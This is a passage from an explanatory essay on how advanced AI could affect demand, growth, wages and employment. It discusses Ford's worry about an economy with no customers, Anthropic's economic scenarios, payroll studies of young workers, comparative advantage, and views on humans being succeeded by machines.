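He illustrates the last part with a sales job. Someone with an hour to sell as many $50 phones as possible can approach either Bill Gates and Warren Buffett or a thousand ordinary people. The thousand people are the better choice, because even a billionaire will not buy 40 phones.

### The elite without customers

Ford's argument is an economic version of the elite-control objection. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, he predicted that ownership of the machines would concentrate in "a shrinking elite" as machines took ordinary people's jobs. The elite would stop investing because they could no longer make money from it, so the argument doesn't require them to be wise or frightened.

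Voluntary pauses in AI development fail because developers don't trust one another to slow down. If Ford is right, mass unemployment would make them all run out of funds together, so stopping wouldn't require them to trust one another or sacrifice anything for the common good.

Until then, though, each company has good reason to keep automating. If a company saves $100 in wages by replacing workers who spent 1% of their income on its products, it loses only $1 of sales, while other businesses lose the other $99. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so Ford's slump is an accident that nobody in the elite can prevent alone.

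### An economy of 100

Whether the slump happens depends on what the owners do with the money they no longer pay in wages. For example, an economy produces 100 a year, of which workers receive 60 in wages and owners 40 in profit. The workers spend everything they earn. The owners spend 15 on themselves and invest 25 in new buildings and machines. Total spending is 60 + 15 + 25 = 100, so businesses sell everything they make.

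Automation then cuts wages to 10, while the economy can still produce 100. If businesses kept selling all that output, the owners would receive 90, 50 more than before.

| What happens to the extra 50 | Workers spend | Owners consume | Owners invest | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners try to save it as cash | 10 | 15 | 25 | 50 |
| Owners spend it on themselves | 10 | 65 | 25 | 100 |
| Owners invest it in machines | 10 | 15 | 75 | 100 |
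| The state taxes it and pays it to workers | 60 | 15 | 25 | 100 |

Ford's slump occurs only in the first row. Sales fall to 50, and after paying wages of 10, the owners have a profit of 40, the same as at the start, so they don't gain the extra 50. The economist Michał Kalecki described the general rule that when workers spend all they earn, owners as a group earn what they spend and invest. With half their capacity idle, the owners might then cut investment from 25 to 5. Sales would fall to 30 and profits to 20, which is Ford's downward spiral.

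The third row leads to the opposite result. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a report from Anthropic's research institute, assumes that an economy's capital is worth about 3.5 years of its output and that 5% of it wears out each year. An economy with an output of 100 would then have capital of 350 and need to invest 17.5 a year to replace what wears out. Investing 25 would increase its capital by 7.5, or about 2%, while investing 75 would increase it by 57.5, or about 16%.

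If machines can do almost all the work, output can grow roughly as fast as the number of machines. Growing at 16% a year, output would more than double in five years. If total wages stayed at 10, workers would then receive less than 5% of output. Growth would be faster than any country has sustained, and most people would get almost nothing from it.

### Can machines be customers?

Ford answers that people ultimately consume everything an economy produces, and that businesses invest only because they expect consumers to buy something later. When General Motors buys steel, the steel counts towards national output only as part of a finished car, and somebody has to buy the car.

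A LessWrong reader replied to Ford that a few people with huge numbers of robots would have to buy fuel and supplies for them, and that this spending would keep the economy going. Ford and the reader are each partly right. Fuel for a robot that makes cars is an input to production, like the steel in the cars, so buying it cannot replace a missing car buyer. But a new robot or data centre is an investment, which counts as final output in national accounts, so the owners can keep demand up by building more of them.

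The owners would need some reason to keep building, but they could be the final customers themselves. They might want longer lives, private space stations or protection from one another. Governments might want weapons. Ford suggests in a footnote that production driven by something other than consumer demand would result in a planned economy like the Soviet Union's. That doesn't follow, because rich people who buy spacecraft from one another are still consumers in a market.

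The phone example is weaker than it looks, because billionaires won't buy thousands of phones but can spend the same money on other things. An economy with a few rich customers would make fewer phones and more of whatever those customers wanted, but it would not necessarily make less in total.

Ford's historical evidence has a similar problem. He compares an automated economy to the slave states of the American South, where plantation owners held most of the wealth and most of the population was poor. He admits that this system lasted for more than two centuries, and explains that the owners survived by selling cotton to outsiders. The world has no outsiders to sell to, but the comparison still shows that an elite can stay rich for a long time while most people have little to spend. The South's economy did collapse after the Union navy blockaded its ports, but the South was also fighting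 a war on its own territory.

### When Ford would still be right

The first row of the table could still happen, and is most likely if automation comes quickly. A phone factory can't switch to making spacecraft within a month, and its owner may sensibly hold cash until it becomes clear what people will buy. Normally, when many people want to save and few want to invest, interest rates fall until borrowing becomes attractive. But central banks can't cut rates far below zero, so if enough people rush to save, rate cuts could fail to raise borrowing enough to match.

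Fear of permanent unemployment could start the slump early. Ford points out that in an ordinary recession, people expect to find work again when the economy recovers. If they came to believe that the jobs were never coming back, they would treat unemployment as an unplanned early retirement and save as much as they could. A one-off government payment wouldn't help much, because they would save that too.

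Ford's scenario also requires governments to fail to act. He proposes taxing businesses and paying people an income, with higher payments for things like continuing their education, so that they can remain customers when nobody needs their work. He thought politicians would be slow to agree, noting that the US Congress was still debating health care reform in 2009, sixteen years after Bill Clinton's attempt. In the World Economic Forum's *The radical solution to robots taking our jobs* (2015), he called a guaranteed income "completely unthinkable" in the politics of the day, though ultimately necessary. But governments can move faster in an emergency. In 2020, the United States began sending payments to most households within weeks of the first pandemic lockdowns.

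Finally, the slump would have to reduce funding for AI research in particular. Ford himself gives a reason to doubt this, because he lists among the signs that his theory is coming true weak consumer spending that pushes investors towards cost-cutting technology, including robotics and artificial intelligence. A company has more reason to save on wages when its sales are falling. If so, a slump would shift money from most industries to AI.

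Ford also assumes that machines will take over routine work long before they can do anything as difficult as AI research. By August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, while people were still stocking most shop shelves. If AI can automate its own development before it causes mass unemployment, the slump will come too late to prevent an intelligence explosion. An explosion that relied on better software could also continue for a while on chips that companies had already bought.

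Even if all these conditions held, Ford's mechanism would probably only delay the singularity. A depression can last a decade, but the knowledge of how to build the machines would survive it, and some investors would still have money.

### Nordhaus's tests

Economists who study growth have mostly asked whether machines could make it accelerate without limit, which is a different question from Ford's. They assume that all savings are invested, which rules out the first row of the table. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus argued that the answer depends on how easily machines can replace people. If machines are good enough substitutes, owners can keep adding them without running short of workers, and growth speeds up as capital accumulates.

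Nordhaus worked out how economic statistics would change as such a singularity approached. Productivity growth would accelerate, capital would receive a rising share of income, and computers and software would make up a rising share of capital. He concluded that a singularity was not near, because productivity growth was not accelerating and the two shares were rising so slowly that it would have been about a century away.

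Nordhaus's data predate today's AI, so they are weak evidence about 2026, but his tests are still useful because anyone can repeat them. They also show how his model differs from Ford's paradox. In the model, workers' share of income falls towards zero as the singularity approaches. Nordhaus treats this as a sign that growth is about to take off, whereas Ford expects the economy to collapse at that point for lack of customers.

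### Bottlenecks protect workers too

Charles Jones, who co-wrote the Anthropic report, is also known for an argument against explosive growth. He, Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that the tasks that are hardest to improve hold back the whole economy. Farming is the standard example. It became far more productive, but people can only eat so much, so they spent a smaller share of their income on food and a larger share on services such as health care and education, where productivity rose slowly.

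This is Amdahl's law applied to an economy, but the limit is less strict because people can partly replace one product with another. Under the formula that Korinek and colleagues use, if a fifth of all tasks became free and unlimited, and the workers and machines that used to do them moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise by about 56%. If half of all tasks became free, output would quadruple, and if 90% did, it would rise a hundredfold. In each case, growth would then stop until somebody automated more tasks.

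A hundredfold increase would certainly change civilisation, so bottlenecks do not rule out a singularity in a loose sense, but they make it depend on the last few tasks, which may take the longest to automate.

Bottlenecks also weaken Ford's argument. As long as some essential tasks need people, the people who do them can charge more as everything else gets cheaper. In the Anthropic report's most extreme scenario, pay outside office and professional work is 34% higher by 2030 than it would be without AI, because jobs such as building and nursing remain hard to automate. These workers are also customers, so their higher pay supports demand. Ford's paradox and runaway growth are therefore both unlikely unless machines do nearly everything.

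### When capital no longer needs labour

In "Capital in the 22nd Century" (December 2025), economist Philip Trammell and AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel consider what happens after the last bottleneck is gone. The essay revisits Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth naturally concentrates because the return on capital exceeds the economy's growth rate.

Piketty's critics had replied that capital needs workers. If owners keep building factories, workers become scarce, wages rise and each new factory earns less, so the concentration of wealth corrects itself. Trammell and Patel think this reply works for the past but not once machines can do everything workers do. Owners can then keep investing without raising wages, and almost all income eventually goes to capital.

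Small differences between owners then grow very large. Suppose two families have equal fortunes and both earn 15% a year. One reinvests four-fifths of its income and the other reinvests one-fifth, so their fortunes grow by 12% and 3% a year. After 30 years, the first family is about twelve times as rich as the second, while a family that started with nothing still has nothing. Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, which countries would have to coordinate because owners could otherwise move their wealth abroad.

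Their scenario extends the third row of the table over decades. In it, the elite have no economic reason to stop investing, because they get richer for as long as they continue.

Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Trammell and Patel assume people will still own everything when AI systems are better than people at running it. If that assumption is wrong, taxing the owners is irrelevant. Beren Millidge's comparison with landowning aristocrats supports this objection, because it suggests that owners who leave management to others gradually lose their share.

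Other economists doubt that the last bottleneck will ever disappear, because some people may always prefer a human nurse or musician. In the standard models that Korinek and colleagues describe, the supply of machines eventually catches up with demand, capital goes back to earning its usual return, and workers receive all the gains. This result depends on people still doing some tasks, so Trammell and Patel can accept it and reply that it applies only while AI is not yet a complete substitute for labour.

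### What investors are doing now

Investors in 2026 are behaving as though they expect to keep their customers. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. That equals more than 2% of annual US output, although some of the spending is abroad. These four companies are therefore already doing what the owners in the third row do.

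Much of the money that funds AI still comes from ordinary consumers. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising, and advertisers pay because they expect people to buy things. If mass unemployment arrived soon, it would reduce the budgets that pay for AI. This is the strongest part of Ford's argument, but it will weaken if the companies come to earn more from selling to one another, other rich owners or governments.

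There are also signs that demand for AI itself is limited, though not because of unemployment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, reports figures from Ramp, a company that tracks business spending. The share of American businesses that pay for AI rose only 0.4 percentage points in August, to 56.1%. The price of a million tokens fell 41% between March and September, from about $1.15 to $0.68, and many businesses chose cheaper models over the most capable ones.

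Ford now expects AI to become "commoditized, cheap and ubiquitous", as he wrote on his website in 2025 in *Download my free book about how AI will automate jobs*. Cheap AI makes it easier to replace workers but harder to profit from developing the next model, so falling prices could discourage investment even if nobody lost their job.

### An economy of $44 trillion

In the lecture in which he announced the singularity, Clark described a "singularity-esque" scenario in which US output reaches about $44 trillion by 2030. Asianet Newsable compares this with $30.77 trillion now and calls it an increase of nearly 50% in four years. The increase is actually about 43%, or a little over 9% a year over four years. If the starting figure is for 2025, the growth takes five years and averages about 7.5% a year.

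This increase is real growth rather than inflation. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which presents the scenario, gives the exact figure as $44.4 trillion at 2025 prices, 32.4% more than the economy would produce without AI. That implies $33.5 trillion without AI, a level the economy would reach from $30.77 trillion in a little over four years at an ordinary growth rate of 2% a year. The $30.77 trillion and $44.4 trillion figures are therefore in roughly the same prices. Most of the growth comes late, with the economy growing by 15% a year by 2030.

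In this scenario, workers' share of income also falls from 60% to 45.2%. Workers as a group would earn about $20.1 trillion a year, the same as without AI (45.2% of $44.4 trillion, compared with 60% of $33.5 trillion). Owners would receive the entire gain of nearly $11 trillion a year.

The model is built on the assumption that someone would buy that extra output. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot produce a slump in which job losses reduce demand and so cause more job losses. Ford describes that mechanism, so the scenario cannot refute him. It does make his worry more specific, because workers' total spending power would not fall there. A slump would have to come from owners who failed to spend or invest their gains, or from workers who saved out of fear.

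The extra growth would also make it easier to pay for Ford's remedy. Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026) notes that the growth could bring in a lot of tax revenue to support workers harmed by AI. Taxing a third of the owners' gain would raise more than $3.5 trillion a year. The obstacle would be political, since the owners would have to accept the tax or lose a fight over it.

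"Singularity-esque" overstates what the model shows, though. Anthropic says the scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, but Korinek and colleagues assume the rapid progress. The growth comes from AI doing existing office work more cheaply and from extra capital. Faster discovery adds very little because research still depends on physical tasks. By 2030, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues note that their model cannot produce a singularity and probably understates AI's effect on research.

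The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas reject forecasts of double-digit growth over the next decade. According to Nolan, they point out that for the world to become ten times richer in 15 years, it would have to grow by 16.6% a year, and at that rate it would be a hundred times richer in 30. Moll lists five conditions that would all have to be met: automation would have to spread faster than it ever has, people would have to keep spending on whatever AI made cheap, no major cyber incident could destroy trust, AI would have to start improving itself, and there would have to be enough demand to absorb the new output. Because of this last condition, he takes Ford's problem seriously as one of several possible obstacles.

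There is little sign yet of the fear that Ford expected to start the spiral. When Anthropic surveyed nearly 11,000 American adults in August, the typical answers implied unemployment of about 5% in 2030, which is not high by historical standards. Only about a tenth of respondents had expectations in line with the extreme scenario. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Anton Korinek, who leads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, said the next year or two will show how quickly AI is spreading and how much it raises productivity. People's expectations could change as quickly, especially if their own children could not find work.

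## The Stanford payroll study: does AI displace human workers?

If AI is beginning to displace workers, beginners may be affected first. The best-known evidence comes from a Stanford study of American payroll records, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It found that by June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed jobs. The study found no sign of widespread job losses.

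### Measuring exposure

The records come from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms that employ over 26 million Americans. The study follows a fixed set of these firms from January 2021, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. Payroll records show who has a job, rather than what employers claim to want in job adverts. But the sample has too many large firms and too many occupations exposed to AI to represent the whole country. Job titles are also missing for about 30% of workers, and the economists filled these gaps where they could with the same person's title from another month.

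The payroll records do not show whether anyone uses AI at work, so the study ranks occupations by how much of their work AI could do. The main ranking comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who used GPT-4 to judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. A task gets half credit if the model would need extra software. A second ranking, from Anthropic, is based on what people ask Claude to do, and it separates tasks they hand over completely from tasks they work on with Claude.

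Brynjolfsson and colleagues sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compare the top two with the bottom three. The table sets each group's employment at 100 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

| Workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Less exposed occupations | 100 | about 110 |
| More exposed occupations | 100 | about 89 |

The exposed group is 21 points behind, which is 19% of the other group's 110. Employment in the exposed group fell by 11%, and the rest of the gap comes from growth in the other group, so the headline figure does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs.

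Hiring of young people in exposed jobs lagged, but the rate at which they left their jobs did not rise, and base pay hardly diverged. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a large change for them barely affects the total.

On the new headline measure, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in August 2025, reported a relative decline of 13%, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) raised this to 16% in November. Comparing those earlier figures with the new one overstates the widening, because they were adjusted for changes that affected a whole firm and the new one is not.

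### Pandemic, college and remote work

Jobs exposed to AI are mostly office jobs. Other changes have also affected these jobs since 2020, including a pandemic boom. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen about 30 points on the same measure. The first 13 points of that fall may only have reversed the boom, but the reversal was complete by late 2022, so it cannot explain the other 17.

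Education is harder to rule out as an alternative explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI shrinks from 18% to 9%. Something unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt graduates' prospects. Or AI may be especially good at what colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education also removes part of AI's effect.

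The most developed rival explanation is remote work. Lambert and Schindler argue in *The Broken Ladder* (2026) that managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners at a distance, so firms whose staff work from home prefer to hire experienced people. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones that people can do from home. Rankings of occupations by AI exposure and by suitability for remote work have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean the rankings were identical.

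Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Analysed separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

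When the Stanford economists made the same correction, using Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work, their gap shrank only from 18% to 15%. They also found a gap in jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The Stanford economists suspect that the two studies disagree because they use different data. Payroll records show who has a job more reliably than online CVs do, but Lambert and Schindler cover more countries. Both studies compare occupations, which differ in too many ways for either study to prove a cause.

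*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) compares firms instead. It covers 5,414 large firms that already stored their code with GitHub and reviewed their contracts on a fixed schedule. GitHub began selling its AI coding assistant, Copilot, to businesses in January 2023. Firms with an early review tended to adopt Copilot sooner, because a contract review is a convenient time to add a product. They had set their review dates before Copilot existed, so the timing is close to random.

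A year after their review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still awaiting review, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical workers. The review changed the decision of only about one firm in five, so the effect on those firms must have been several times larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that technical hiring at those firms fell 29%, from about 55 hires a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while firms hired as many experienced engineers as before and dismissed no more people than usual.

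This is the best evidence that AI has caused some of the decline, because a contract date has no obvious connection with remote work or interest rates. But it covers only one product, and the data end in mid-2025. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Raymond and Dillon estimate that a general slump in these occupations accounts for at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022. Graduates whom these firms turned away may also have found work at smaller ones.

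### The graduates of 2026

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu looked for signs that AI had raised unemployment among new graduates, using the monthly household survey behind the official American unemployment rate. They thought 2026 might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for it to affect this group. But unemployment among new graduates did not spike in June, July or August compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this wider measure also showed no significant increase in 2026.

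The payroll study and Fairlie and Wu's study could both be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop reduces employment in exposed occupations without adding to unemployment. The household survey also has few respondents in any narrow group, so it could miss a modest effect.

It is less clear how well the 19% describes the country. In the government's much larger American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 was only about 2 points, and possibly zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll sample. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ most in education, health and public administration. Government payroll-based records are closer to the Stanford result. In *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds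 in the most exposed combinations of industry and state falls by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release.

These studies make it likely that AI has reduced the hiring of beginners in some office jobs, especially programming. The size of the effect outside large firms is unknown. The studies also suggest that a small elite would struggle to prevent job displacement even if it wanted to, because thousands of managers decide separately whether to hire junior workers, and the developers who control the models profit from selling to those managers.

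### When nearly every job is exposed

These methods would work badly for strong AI, because they rely on comparisons with workers whom AI affects less. If strong AI eliminated half the jobs in every occupation, the rate of job loss would be the same in more and less exposed occupations. Economists would see the loss in total employment, but they would have no unaffected group to help them identify the cause.

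People who lose work to AI today can also move to work that AI does badly or has made more valuable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes research in which demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. A writer who retrained as a programmer would gain little if strong AI could do both jobs.

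The same limits may be protecting experienced workers for now. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment of young workers fell most where people hand whole tasks to AI. Where people mostly work with AI, employment was flat or rising, especially for older workers. One possible reason is that AI has learned what people write down, such as procedures and textbook knowledge, but not what they pick up through years of practice. Strong AI would also have the knowledge that people gain through practice.

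Managers already expect some of this. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed 1,435 German firms and asked managers to imagine needing more capacity. They told some managers, chosen at random, that the extra work was standardised, and others that it required judgement. Those told it required judgement were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior, by about half a point on a five-point scale. But managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of both juniors and experienced workers over the next two years, with a larger reduction for juniors.

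Rost and Stephany also ask how firms will get experienced workers if AI does the tasks on which beginners used to learn. This concern gives some support to Kaczynski's assumption that people who delegate a task lose the ability to do it. Firms could lose that ability by no longer training replacements, even if current employees keep their skills.

### A hundred analyses or ten care visits

Even if strong AI were better than people at everything, employers might still hire people. Economists have an old argument for this, comparative advantage, which they usually apply to trade between countries.

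Suppose an AI system that controls a robot can produce 100 analyses or make 10 care visits in an hour, while a person can produce one analysis or make one visit. The AI is better at both, but in the six minutes it spends on each visit, it could have produced ten analyses. A person who makes a visit gives up only one analysis. As long as AI time is limited, it makes sense for the AI to do analyses and the person to do visits.

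This guarantees the person something useful to do, but not a decent wage. If the two kinds of visit are equally good, nobody will pay a person more than an AI visit would cost. When an AI-hour costs $1 and covers ten visits, each visit is worth $0.10. The person makes one visit an hour, so an hour of their time is also worth $0.10. The last column shows how long the person must work to buy food that costs $6 a day.

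| Price of an AI-hour | Value of an analysis | Value of a visit | Person's hourly wage | Work needed for a day's food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.01 | $0.10 | $0.10 | 60 hours |
| $30 | $0.30 | $3 | $3 | 2 hours |
| $300 | $3 | $30 | $30 | 12 minutes |

The person has the same skills in the first and last rows. The wage is higher in the last row because computing power is scarce, so each hour of AI time has more valuable uses elsewhere. In the first row, the person can work every hour of the day and still starve, even though the economy has a use for their labour.

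Cheap AI would make anything that AI alone can produce cheap too. An hour's wage buys ten analyses in every row of the table. But food also requires land and energy, which stay scarce however many machines there are. If data centres compete for them, as in Moravec's picture of robotic industries outbidding people for matter and space, food could become more expensive while wages fell.

Warnings that AI will displace workers usually cite horses. After engines arrived, horses kept a comparative advantage in some kinds of haulage, but most horses' work no longer paid for their feed and stabling. The comparison is too harsh because people, unlike horses, can own property and vote. People who own part of the machines, or who can tax the owners, could live well on a wage of ten cents an hour.

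### Restrepo and Korinek on wages after strong AI

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which computing power can do all valuable work. He divides work into "bottleneck" work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, and "supplementary" work, which is useful but doesn't have to increase for growth to continue. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work, and people may keep some of the supplementary work.

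In Restrepo's model, wages move towards the value of the computing power it would take to replace the worker. Replacing an hour of the care visitor's work takes a tenth of an AI-hour, so the visitor's hourly wage is a tenth of the AI-hour's price. Wages do not have to collapse, because computing power may stay valuable for a long time. But workers' share of income falls towards zero as output grows with the supply of computers. If workers earn 60 out of 100 today and still earn 60 when output is 10,000, their share falls from 60% to 0.6%. At that point, output would hardly fall if everyone stopped working, which explains the paper's title.

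In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh focus on how wages change during the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that can do every task a person can. They wrote the paper before Korinek's work on Anthropic's scenarios. Their model ranks tasks by complexity and has machines take over increasingly complex ones. Wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment in machines. Automation lowers wages by crowding people into fewer tasks, while investment raises them by making the remaining tasks more valuable.

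In one scenario, there are always more complex tasks that only people can do, and wages can rise forever. In two others, machines can do every task after 20 years and 5 years, respectively. Wages in these two scenarios can rise for a while and then collapse. The collapse may begin before machines can do every task if automation proceeds faster than investment.

A healthy job market in 2026 is therefore compatible with all three scenarios. Korinek and Suh would expect rising pay for nurses and experienced engineers if people will always have essential work to do, but they might also expect it some years before that work runs out. The payroll records don't show which is true, because the two cases differ in tasks that machines have not yet reached.

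Restrepo and Korinek also differ in emphasis on how bad the long-run outcome would be. In Restrepo's account, wages eventually settle at the value of the computing power that workers save, which could be high or low. Korinek and Suh stress that scarce resources such as land can make the fall in wages worse. The care-visit table is consistent with both, because the outcome depends on how the price of an AI-hour compares with the price of food.

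### AI as an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this picture is a poor guide to the coming decades. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world, rather than with a rival species. It distinguishes three stages: inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and adoption by people and organisations. Fast progress in the first stage does not ensure fast progress in the last.

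Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and banks to be at least as slow with AI, because mistakes there have serious consequences and regulators will want evidence of safety.

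Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control of AI, and they expect this to create jobs. As machines do more of the work, people would spend more of their time specifying what AI should do, checking the results and limiting what it can access. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power. A very capable system has little power if nobody gives it access to money, networks or weapons. This is a stronger form of the argument that an AI without allies and employees can't rule, but it has the same weakness, since operators may give the AI that access.

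The new evidence on adoption is mixed. By mid-2025, two and a half years after Copilot's launch, 62% of the firms in Raymond and Dillon's sample had bought it. That is quick for large companies, but all of them already had a contract with GitHub, and programmers are unusually easy to supply with new software. The firms' total technical headcount did not change in the first year, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

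Their argument is weakest for AI companies. A developer that uses its own model for research does not need to wait for a hospital's approval or rebuild a factory, and METR's estimate that Anthropic roughly doubled its pace suggests that such a company can adopt its own product quickly. AI research could therefore speed up for years while most workplaces changed slowly. By the time the resulting systems reached those workplaces, they might be able to do whole jobs, and so require much less reorganisation.

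Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the technology will arrive soon, whereas Restrepo assumes it will exist and asks only where the economy ends up. Someone could accept his conclusion about the long run and theirs about the next thirty years. They do disagree about whether machines will eventually be able, and allowed, to do all essential work.

### Heirs, mergers and human company

People could also lose their place as the dominant beings on Earth, whatever happens to their wages. Some who expect this don't see it as a disaster. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, which would inherit our culture and knowledge instead of our genes. He thought we could retire as parents do when their children can manage alone.

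The comparison with children makes succession sound gentler than it might be. Parents usually hope to see their children flourish, not to be replaced by them within their own lifetimes, and most people never agreed to have these heirs. The comparison also holds only if the machines would have lives worth living. If Searle is right that a program can behave intelligently without having a mind, the machine descendants Moravec describes might carry on our science without being able to enjoy it.

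Ray Kurzweil thinks the implants he predicts would keep people from being left behind, because advances in AI would make them more intelligent too. On this view, AI would not displace people who had the implants, just as literacy did not displace people who could read.

People who refused or could not afford the implants would still face displacement by those who had them. Those with implants might also keep less of themselves than Kurzweil suggests. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicts that the non-biological intelligence created in 2045 will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he wrote. If almost all of a merged person's thinking happens in the machine part, it's hard to say what the biological part contributes, and a rival with no biological part might do just as well.

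In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) propose a looser merger that needs no implants. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence, such as language and writing, came from new ways for minds to work together, and that the next will come from mixed groups of people and AI agents. They cite research showing that reasoning models simulate debates between different points of view as they work through a problem, even though developers rewarded the models only for correct answers.

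That is good evidence that discussion helps thinking, but not that the discussion needs people, since the models held it by themselves. Evans and colleagues expect most of the minds in their future society to be non-biological. They compare its institutions to a courtroom, which works because "judge" and "attorney" are well-defined roles no matter who fills them. If so, there would be no reason to keep a human judge once a machine could fill the role.

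Many people would disagree about the judge. A defendant may want to be judged by someone who could be in the same position one day, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. People may prefer humans in other roles too. Audiences still follow human chess championships, although computers have beaten the best players since the late 1990s. Parents may want a human teacher for a small child, and someone who is dying may want a person to hold their hand.

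If patients in the care-visit example value human company for its own sake, an AI visit is no longer an equally good substitute, and the price of an AI-hour no longer sets the wage. This preference could support a lot of income. Suppose output grows from 100 to 1,000 and people spend a tenth of it on things they specifically want a human to do. Workers would then receive 100, compared with 60 in wages now.

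The money might go to very few of them, as in chess, where only a handful of the millions who play earn a good living. Preferences also depend on price. A patient who would choose a human visitor at the same cost might accept a machine if the human cost $30 and the machine ten cents. People would also need incomes to pay for human company, which again raises Ford's worry about who owns the machines.

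Customers' preference for humans protects some jobs better than others. Some patients want a human nurse, but few people care whether a human wrote their electricity bill or designed the next AI model. People could therefore keep many jobs that involve being with other people while machines took over the research that determines how fast AI improves. Keeping humans in decisions that machines make faster would take something stronger than customers' preferences, such as a law requiring a human judge.
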